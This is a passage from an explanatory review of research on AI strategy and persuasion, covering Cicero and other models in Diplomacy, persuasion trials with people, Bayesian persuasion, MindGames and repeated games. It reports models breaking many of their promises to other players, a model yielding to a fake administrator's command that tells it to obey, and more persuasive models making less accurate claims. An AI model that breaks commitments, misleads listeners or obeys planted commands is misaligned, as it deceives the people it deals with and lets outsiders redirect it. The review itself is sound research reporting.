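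Cicero won 20 of the games. This is less lopsided than it sounds, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places. If every place had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games. Chance alone would produce 20 or more wins roughly once in a hundred such sets of games, so Cicero very probably did play better. The number of centres held at the end is more informative, because it compares players of the same power:

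| Power | People, average centres | Cicero, average centres |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero was ahead of the human average with all seven powers, though only narrowly with Italy, which has to coordinate armies and fleets carefully. Some of the human averages come from very few games. People played France 14 times but England only five.

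### Measuring persuasion by changed orders

Persuasion is harder to count than centres, because a player who does what an ally suggested may have planned to do it anyway. Wongkamjan and colleagues solved this by asking people to enter the orders they were planning before negotiations began. For Cicero, they recorded the planner's orders at the same point. Suppose one player suggests an order $a$ to another, whose initial orders are $I$ and final orders are $F$. The suggestion counts as persuasion if

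$$a \in F \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin I$$

For example, if Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and the fleet goes to Sweden, that counts as persuasion. If Germany had already planned to move there before the talks, it wouldn't count, however eloquent England's message was. This measure is close to a direct test of rhetorical skill.

A program searched more than 27,000 messages for suggestions. After training on Diplomacy messages that people had annotated, it translated each message into abstract meaning representation, a notation that shows who does what to whom. In a sample of about 4,800 messages that experts checked, 81% of the cases of persuasion it reported were real, and it found 72% of the real ones.

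Cicero and the human players both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. Their success rates differed:

| Sender | Recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

People were about twice as likely as Cicero to persuade another person, but the number of attempts was modest. People sent each other 2,276 messages, and Cicero sent them 6,960. An attempt rate of 8% implies about 180 attempts by people and 560 by Cicero, with around 40 and 60 successes. Cicero may therefore have changed as many human orders as people did, simply because it wrote three times as many messages to them.

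The detector's errors probably don't explain the gap. It looked back only one message, so it missed persuasion that built up over a long exchange. People seem more likely than Cicero to persuade this way, since Cicero's messages come from specific planned orders that a program can easily recognise. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Cicero asks for things that the recipient is likely to do anyway, so some of its requests would match the recipient's initial orders and couldn't count as persuasion. Making such requests would be sensible strategy, but it would lower Cicero's persuasion score. The human players could also often tell which powers Cicero controlled. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, they averaged 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. Some may have ignored good arguments because they came from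 a program.

### Suspicion of an honest player

How people judged Cicero's honesty supports this last explanation. Players marked each message they received as true or false, and they suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet Cicero broke its commitments less often. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a broken commitment whenever a player said they would give an order and then didn't. This happened in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of messages between people.

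These last percentages are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real. The program also couldn't detect false promises of friendship that didn't mention a particular move, a common kind of lie among human players. Still, Cicero's design makes a low rate plausible.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of their 2,276 messages to each other (about 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied more freely to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge. The players weren't good at detecting each other's lies, and correctly identified only five of the 45.

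Being believed is part of persuasion, so a player who tells the truth and still arouses suspicion has a weakness as a negotiator. But the suspicion may depend on who the other players think wrote the messages, as well as on what the messages say. A better comparison would show players Cicero's messages under a human name, or human messages labelled as Cicero's.

### Where Cicero's strategy came from

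Cicero was better than people at winning these games but worse at persuading. This resembles a double dissociation, although the evidence on persuasion is weaker because people distrust programs.

Meta built Cicero's strategy and dialogue as separate parts and trained them differently, so it isn't surprising that its strategy could be strong while its persuasion was ordinary. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the language model was given an intent, so it mostly didn't have to learn which actions were legal and useful. Cicero's strategy came from self-play, search and records of human moves. Its success shows that winning at Diplomacy doesn't require exceptional persuasion, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model could learn strategy from text.

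Diplodocus, a program Meta researchers developed for the silent game, makes the separation even clearer because it had no language at all. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who also worked on Cicero, describes its style in *AI Finds A Way*. Early in the game, it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval power. It often gave up areas people would consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend. Zijlstra found this approach effective, and he credits what he learned from it with helping him match the program's performance for a long time in one tournament. This is one player's recollection, but it shows that a record of moves can convey a strategy without commentary, at least to someone who already understands the game.

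### General-purpose models as players

To learn more about what models learn from text, researchers need players whose strategy and messages come from the same network. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models with no special training for the game. A program gave each model a written description of the board, including each unit's nearest enemies and supply centres, and a list of all legal moves. Each turn, the models negotiated for three rounds and then wrote their orders.

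The model being tested always played France, in 20 games, and a small language model called Devstral-Small played the other six powers. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. The score was

$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + C + W\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

where $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year in which the player was eliminated, or the last possible year for a player who survived, $C$ is the number of supply centres, and $W$ is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The published scores imply that the years are counted from 1900. A player who survives to 1925 with ten centres would then score 35, and one who wins in 1915 with 18 centres would score 53.

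OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with an average of 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6. Among models whose number of parameters is public, the larger ones generally did better:

| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
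| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 24 billion | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The relation isn't strict, since Llama beat a Qwen model with more than three times as many parameters. The scores also rose with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, with a correlation of 0.65. Models that write answers people like tend to play Diplomacy better, but the correlation leaves more than half of the variation in scores unexplained. The correlation could arise because larger and better-trained models are better at both.

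Duffy and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning emerges naturally from large-scale language modelling. Their results show that a model can play Diplomacy reasonably well without having practised it, but not that it learned to do so from text alone, because they tested chat models rather than base models. The models also played France, the easiest power, against six copies of a small model, which are weak opponents. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that both choices limit how far the results generalise.

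*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results for a newer model, GPT-5.4, in a different test. Playing Austria, it reached seven centres in its best game but typically finished with four, and it came close to elimination in 27% of games. It also kept changing its stated intention, using eight or more overlapping labels such as pressing Serbia and securing the Balkans. The paper's own system, COS-PLAY, which uses language models and a stored set of skills, usually went from exploring to preparing to defending. It also reached seven centres in its best game and never fell below the three that Austria starts with. Scores depend on the power and the opponents, so these aren't comparable with those of Duffy and colleagues. But GPT-5.4's changes of intention fit the concern that a text predictor may lose track of a plan that takes many consistent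 turns.

### Two leading models with and without talk

Duffy and colleagues had the models rate their relations with each other, from enemy to ally, after each round of negotiations. These ratings usually fell as a player grew stronger. Unlike the other top player, o3 stayed on unusually good terms with its opponents even when it had a large army. The researchers suspected this was holding o3 back, because it was reluctant to attack its allies, so they had both top players play the silent version too.

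| Version | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Without messages | 3.1 | 0.021 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The silent games are therefore fair evidence that o3 was the stronger strategist against these opponents. The games with messages showed no clear difference between the two models.

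The data don't establish that talk reduced o3's lead, even though the lead was statistically significant in only one of the two conditions. The two p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points, which give the 2.45-point change in the lead a standard error of nearly 2.8. A change of this size could easily be chance.

If the effect is real, it would be a case of successful persuasion interfering with strategy. A player who makes allies easily can gain from them only by knowing when to use their help and when to break with them. Alternatively, Kimi-K2 might have gained more from talking. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by letting a model exchange messages for half of a game, then silencing all players and seeing whether the model still spares its former allies.

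### Holding back and being told to attack

The smaller models had a conspicuous weakness. They often ordered their units to hold, which means to stay where they are. A unit that holds all game can't capture anything. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times to encourage attacks, without changing the models themselves. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell each time:

| Prompt | Hold orders |
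|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| Support your own attacks first | 45.8% |
| Most holds waste a turn, and failed attacks still tie down enemies | 40.8% |
| Holding never wins, with a target for captures and more examples | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt. With the last prompt, it won 9 of 10 and captured nearly twice as many centres. Chance would produce such a difference only about 2% of the time.

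The model's parameters were the same throughout, so it could already write the winning orders but tended not to. A low score with a neutral prompt can therefore understate a model's ability. Karvonen's chess network also had some ability that it didn't use by default.

However, the prompts differed in more than tone. The last one included more examples of support orders, and Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded 18% more often with it. The prompts also contained strategic advice from a person who had worked out that the models held too often, so some of the strategy came from that person. The experiment shows that the models could carry out a better approach, but not that they could have found it. A better test of strategic competence would include positions where holding is right and check whether the model holds. A model that attacks because the prompt says holding never wins should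 do badly in those positions.

The researchers had noticed that orders from previous rounds influenced the models. In another experiment, they replayed one phase of a game many times with Devstral-Small controlling every power, and more of its orders succeeded when the list of earlier orders was removed from the prompt. Training on text prediction may encourage this habit, because it favors continuing a visible pattern, even one made up of the model's own poor orders. Bakhtin and colleagues noticed something similar in Cicero, whose language model was more likely to write short or incoherent messages after it had already sent one.

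### Broken promises and attempts to win over enemies

Duffy and colleagues also checked whether models kept their promises. In eight games for each of four models, GPT-4o identified the promises France made and judged whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. All four models broke promises to support another unit or join an attack (66% to 76%) much more often than promises to stay neutral (10% to 30%).

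The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models understand how promises limit their strategic options, since promises of support restrict a player most. But some of these betrayals may instead have been errors. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas keeping a promise of support requires a correct order at the right time, and support orders were a frequent source of mistakes. An experimenter could distinguish betrayals from errors by checking whether the model gained anything by breaking the promise, or whether it had tried to give the order and written it incorrectly.

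In one test, lies and fake commands also persuaded models more often than good arguments did. The model playing Turkey had a single phase to improve relations with six powers that all regarded it as an enemy, using a method that the researchers had chosen. Mistral-Small played the other powers. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy hardly worked. Lies and apologies did better, and lies succeeded in 11% of attempts. A fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey succeeded in 31%.

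Success here meant only that Mistral-Small no longer rated Turkey as an enemy. Unlike Wongkamjan and colleagues' method, the test didn't measure whether the model then gave different orders. A model that obeys a fake command is also mishandling instructions rather than responding to skilful wording. The result is therefore little help in predicting how well these models would persuade people, which other researchers have studied in trials with the public.

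### Which messages go with gains in human games

In games between people, how players talk is correlated with how well they do. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label every message in 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy for eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. They then compared each player's use of a tactic in a year with the number of centres the player gained or lost that year.

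All eight tactics correlated positively with gains, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.20 for building rapport and 0.24 for discussing moves. These correlations are small. Squaring them shows that each tactic by itself could account for between about 2% and 6% of the variation in gains. Programs that used the tactics and the length of messages to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

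Players who write more use more of every tactic, so Li and colleagues also estimated the relationships after adjusting for the number of words and sentences. Some of them changed direction:

| Tactic | Simple correlation with gains | Coefficient after adjusting for volume |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Sharing information about others | 0.18 | −0.15 |
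| Reassurance | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The two columns use different scales, so only their signs are comparable. The adjusted analysis also let the effect of each tactic vary with message length, which makes a single coefficient hard to interpret. But the sign changes show that some of the simple correlations may reflect how much a player wrote.

Even the adjusted figures don't show that talking causes gains. Apologies, for example, had a correlation of 0.18, but a player may capture an ally's centre and then apologise in the same year, in which case the gain caused the apology. A player whose neighbours want to cooperate will also have more moves to discuss and an easier time capturing centres. An experienced player may both negotiate and plan well, so that good messages accompany good orders without causing them. Winners did use more of the tactics than losers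 with the same number of centres, especially at five and six centres. This makes it less likely that a strong position alone explains the difference, but winners may simply be better players.

Discussing moves, the best predictor, also involves strategy as well as rhetoric. A message that proposes a sound joint attack is valuable because the attack is sound. Two players could discuss moves equally often and get very different results if only one had worked out what would happen next.

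Li and colleagues then trained three language models to imitate 18,420 messages from phases in which the human sender's position improved. The models' use of the tactics became more like that of people. As in STaR, the training examples were selected by their results, but here people wrote them, and a message may not have caused the improvement for which it was selected. Like the model trained on art dealers' transcripts, a model trained this way could learn to sound like a successful player without learning what made that player successful. Li and colleagues didn't have the trained models play the game, and they note that it is not yet known whether more human-like negotiation would win more often.

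## Experiments on persuasion

Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to different persuaders, measure persuasion more directly than Diplomacy games do. In the largest recent trials, language models persuaded people better than expert humans did, mostly by giving them a lot of information quickly. But a persuader also has to choose what to reveal to a particular listener, and good wording can hide a poor choice. To measure how good that choice is, an experiment needs a listener that isn't swayed by wording.

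### Models against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something other than politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. This partly avoids a problem with Cicero's games, in which people knew they were facing a program. However, instant replies of about 300 words may have revealed which partners were models.

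The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the statements they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | Models' lead (points) |
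|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models' lead over the debaters has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

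The fourth experiment measured donations. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

These are large effects for a single conversation, but they mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The trials involved only strangers typing to each other, so they don't show how models compare with people who speak face to face or already have the listener's trust.

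### Many claims and little tailoring

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor, which suggests that listeners responded to false claims as well as true ones. The experiment can't isolate the effect of claims, because the limit also changed the length and speed of messages.

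An earlier set of trials compared giving people more information with tailoring arguments to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. In each conversation, the model was randomly given one of eight instructions. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences, did worse than this basic instruction.

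Giving the model information about the listener, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average. Tailoring a message is more strategic than using the same one for everyone, since the message then depends on who will respond to it. The small gain suggests that models can persuade people without much tailoring. However, a model without this information could still adapt to the listener's replies, and a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message it had written. The conversation may have helped because the model responded to objections, or because it had room for more claims.

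In the 2026 experiments on opinions, the researchers told every model to rely on information because this had worked in the earlier trials. The models' success is therefore strong evidence of rhetorical skill, but weaker evidence about whether they would have chosen the best general approach themselves.

### What post-training adds to persuasion

The 2025 trials also give some idea of how persuasive a model is before anyone trains it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues took open models of different sizes and trained each to imitate the same 100,000 general conversations. After this training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinions by about 6 points. Among the models trained this way, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining added 1.83 points. A good deal of persuasive ability therefore seems to come from text prediction followed by ordinary imitation.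 The trials didn't test base models, so they can't show how much the imitation contributed.

The researchers then tried two ways of making the open models more persuasive. One was training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from earlier trials, which added a statistically insignificant 0.26 points. This is some reason to doubt that imitating successful Diplomacy messages would help a model win.

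The other method added 2.32 points. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most. The second model had learned to make this prediction from 56,283 conversations. This raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The persuader's parameters stayed the same, so the small model could already write more persuasive replies than it usually did, but it needed the second model to pick them out.

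Commercial post-training can have an even larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assume are about the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. But greater persuasiveness often reduced accuracy. The more persuasive version's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to provide information, and 78% of the time with other instructions.

### A prosecutor's choice of evidence

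Part of persuasion doesn't depend on wording. Economists study this part as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what a receiver will learn and the receiver updates their beliefs correctly. In the standard example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor investigated.

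If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. If it always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

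This is just enough for a conviction, and 60% of defendants get an incriminating result. Out of 100 defendants, the judge would convict:

| Investigation | Guilty (of 30) | Innocent (of 70) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Incriminates all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Incriminates all the guilty and half of the innocent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

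In the last row, the prosecutor's investigation incriminates too many innocent defendants. An incriminating result implies a probability of guilt of only 0.46, so the judge acquits everyone. No investigation can get more than 60% of defendants convicted on average, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty on average, and only 30 in 100 defendants are.

The judge knows that half of the people convicted are innocent. The investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate, because following the prosecutor's evidence gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as acquitting everyone. Only the prosecutor benefits, and could do so with a one-word report.

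The prosecutor's advantage depends on committing to a reporting rule before seeing the result, just as the house buyer's advantage in Schelling's example depends on a bet. Without that commitment, the prosecutor would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would learn to ignore the reports.

### Training a model to persuade another model

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to design a test in which one language model, the sender, tries to change the opinion of another, the receiver. The receiver first rates a debatable claim on a seven-point scale, from strong opposition to strong support. The sender then writes either a single message or one in each of three rounds, and its score is the change in the receiver's rating. With three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored an average of 1.27 points, GPT-4o 0.62 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model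 0.42.

They also trained a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, by rewarding it for these gains. This is outcome training. The receiver during training was always the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the researchers tested the sender on two other receivers as well. These are its average gains over three rounds, using one of the two training algorithms they tried:

| Receiver | Before training | After training |
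|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The improvement carried over to other receivers, so the sender hadn't merely learned to exploit one model's weakness. But the untrained sender gained over six times as much from Mistral as from Llama, a much larger difference than training made. The scores may reflect how easily the receiver's opinion changes as much as how well the sender argues. Forty-five people reviewed 149 conversations with the Llama receiver, and Cheng and You report that its opinions changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. That supports the use of this receiver, but doesn't show that people would have changed their own minds.

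The test also lacks the feature that makes the prosecutor's problem purely strategic, a binding rule for what the sender will report. The senders write free text, so a higher score can come from better wording as well as a better choice of information. To measure strategic disclosure, Cheng and You compared the senders' successive messages and found that larger models repeated themselves less. This is weak evidence of strategy, because a sender can vary its messages without choosing well what to reveal.

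The results show that rewards can make a small model more persuasive to other models, but not that it learned to solve problems like the prosecutor's. A more direct test would be to give a model the prosecutor's numbers and ask what share of innocent defendants the investigation should incriminate. The model should answer 3/7, and its answer should change correctly when the prior probability of guilt changes.

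### Asking before telling

The game MindGames comes closer to isolating strategy. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether a persuader can work out what someone knows and wants, then use this to change their choice. The persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals' effects, and the target knows five of them. The persuader can withhold facts but can't lie.

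The researchers set up each game so that telling the target everything fails. For example, suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target gives each proposal a point for an effect it likes and takes one away for an effect it dislikes. The scores might be:

| Missing facts the target learns | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A's advantage | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (it keeps its first choice in a tie) |
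| A's advantage and C's drawback | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four, including two advantages of B | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The target was a program that always chose the proposal with the best score on the facts it had. It answered questions about what it knew and wanted, but never volunteered anything. Eloquence had no effect on it. A persuader who revealed $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, would have to include both useful facts and neither of the two harmful ones. The probability of this is

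$$\frac{7^n - 2 \times 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

It is highest when $n$ is six, at about 7.5%. The researchers set a slightly stricter standard of 10% for chance.

In one version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of these games, and people in 22%. In the other version, the persuader had to ask for this information. People succeeded in 29% of these games and o1-preview in 18%, which wasn't significantly above chance. The model usually revealed facts too soon. Its first message revealed 2.3 on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and once the target knew too much, the persuader could no longer win.

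### The same game with human targets

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program that had played the target with people. In one experiment, the human targets received a list of likes and dislikes and earned a bonus for choosing according to it. In another, they used their own preferences. The targets didn't know whether the persuader was a person.

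| Target | What the target knows and wants | o3's success | People's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own preferences | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When the target's knowledge and wishes were hidden, o3 almost always failed to persuade the program but persuaded people about half the time. It did so without asking more questions. With human targets who had assigned preferences, it asked 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per game.

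To find out why this worked, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3 and the human persuaders would each have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Both therefore persuaded human targets without the careful choice of facts that the program required.

Rhetoric may explain part of the difference. In one conversation, o3 seemed to argue that tight safety controls often hide problems, which challenges the target's values instead of supplying a missing fact. But human targets also volunteered information that the persuader would otherwise have had to ask for. And when two options were equally good for the target, the program always kept its first choice, while a person might agree to the persuader's proposal. Human targets almost never chose worse than the program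 would have, so the persuaders weren't succeeding by talking them into mistakes.

### Poor planning or a missing question

Moore and colleagues conclude that skill at persuasion and skill at planning about other minds can occur separately. Their comparison resembles a double dissociation, since people did better than o3 with the hidden program, but o3 did better when the targets were human. However, o3's lead with human targets was statistically significant only when it could see what they knew and wanted. When this information was hidden, the lead could have been due to chance.

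When o3 could see the program's knowledge and preferences, it chose the right facts nearly three times as often as people did. Wording couldn't have helped there, so this is good evidence of strategic competence. Its specific weakness was that it didn't find out what it needed to know before it acted.

That weakness may depend on how the experimenter presents the game. Moore and colleagues tested o1-preview on several variations of the hidden version, with 20 games each. A hint that it could ask about the target's preferences didn't improve its results. Showing it a complete successful game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. When it had to choose explicitly each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it succeeded 80% of the time. Even with so few games, chance is unlikely to explain such a large change. The model could evidently use the answers once it asked for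 them. But people succeeded without this help, and recognising that a question is needed is part of strategy.

The designs support the claim about persuasion more firmly than the claim about planning. Thousands of people took part in the trials against debaters and canvassers. In the experiments with human targets, Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the stated preferences, which left 18 to 43 games for o3 in each condition. The evidence of poor planning comes from 200 games against the program, but they all used one unusual task. A target that never volunteers anything may be unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on cooperative conversation. Moore and colleagues also say that o3 may have failed because it had limited memory or trouble keeping track of what the target knew.

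A newer result suggests that the weakness doesn't extend to all models or all planning about beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports a test of whether a model could plan a series of actions to lead others to certain beliefs, without persuading them in conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and did better than the human participants, though its success depended more on the context than theirs did. The tasks differ too much from MindGames to show that GPT-5 would ask the right questions there.

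The results for o1-preview and o3 show that a model can persuade people well and still miss an obvious step in planning. But both models had been trained on outcomes, so their failure doesn't show what a model can learn from text prediction alone. This weakness would matter most with a listener who reveals nothing unless asked, as an experienced buyer might when negotiating a price.

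## Bargaining games, simulated crises and business agents

MindGames ends with a single choice by the target. A negotiator or a shopkeeper makes many choices in a row, while people with other aims hide what they know and respond to each move. Researchers have tested language models in such games and put them in charge of simulated and real shops. All of these models had post-training, so their results reflect text prediction followed by further training. In several of the studies, models described a situation better than they acted in it.

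### Predicting an opponent and choosing a reply

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, divide strategic thinking into a belief about what the other player will do, an evaluation of the possible actions, and a choice. They tested eight models in three one-round games and compared the models' choices with the best reply in theory rather than with those of human players.

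In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Suppose the fraction is 2/3. A player who expects the others to choose at random, with an average of 50, should pick about 33. A player who expects the others to reason this way should pick about 22. Reasoning $k$ levels deep gives

$$x_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

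which approaches zero. Zero for everyone is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. But zero is a poor choice against people who stop after one or two levels, so a good player has to match the depth to the opponent.

Several models adjusted their depth of reasoning to the opponent. OpenAI's o3 usually reasoned two levels deep against people and chose the equilibrium immediately against other language models, experts and itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning typically used two levels against people, four against language models and the equilibrium against experts. When told how deeply the opponent would reason, most models could work out the best reply even at considerable depth. Many errors in this game were arithmetic.

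Another game has no stable chain of replies. Two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20 again. In equilibrium, players choose at random, with probabilities that make each request worth the same. Asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus a bonus of 20 if the other player asks for 20, so the other player must do that with probability 1/20. The same reasoning gives the rest:

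| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Several models chose requests in this range, but each kept returning to one or a few of them, even at a higher temperature. This does not lower a model's average earnings in a single game against an equilibrium player, because every request in the range earns 20 on average. It would be a serious weakness in repeated play, where an opponent who knows that a model always asks for 19 can ask for 18 and collect 38.

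Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli conclude that strategic reasoning can emerge "from language modeling objectives alone". Their experiment can't show this, because none of the eight models they tested was a base model. The models were o3, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and smaller models from Mistral and Qwen. Reasoning models were clearly better than the others at finding best replies, which suggests that outcome training contributed. The third game was a table of payoffs with no story, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answer, but the game doesn't separate the effects of different stages of training.

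### Cooperation when the game repeats

A one-round game gives players no reason to build or protect a reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, and that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the opponent cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, and each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, the expected totals are

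$$\text{cooperate: } \frac{3}{1-\delta} \qquad \text{defect: } 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating earns more than defecting if $\delta$ is more than 1/2. When $\delta$ is 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. When it is 0.25, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3. A player who always cooperates therefore makes the better choice only in the first game.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises tournaments of this game that Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran in 2025, covering nearly 32,000 decisions by language models. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which proved disastrous against hostile opponents, and Anthropic's Claude was the most flexible. The models' written rationales covered the opponent's strategy and how long the game might last, but the OpenAI models'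 results suggest that such reasoning doesn't guarantee a suitable choice. The tournaments were evolutionary, so successful strategies spread from one round to the next. A model's result therefore depends on which strategies it meets, and doesn't measure how close it came to the best possible play.

### Simulated nuclear crises

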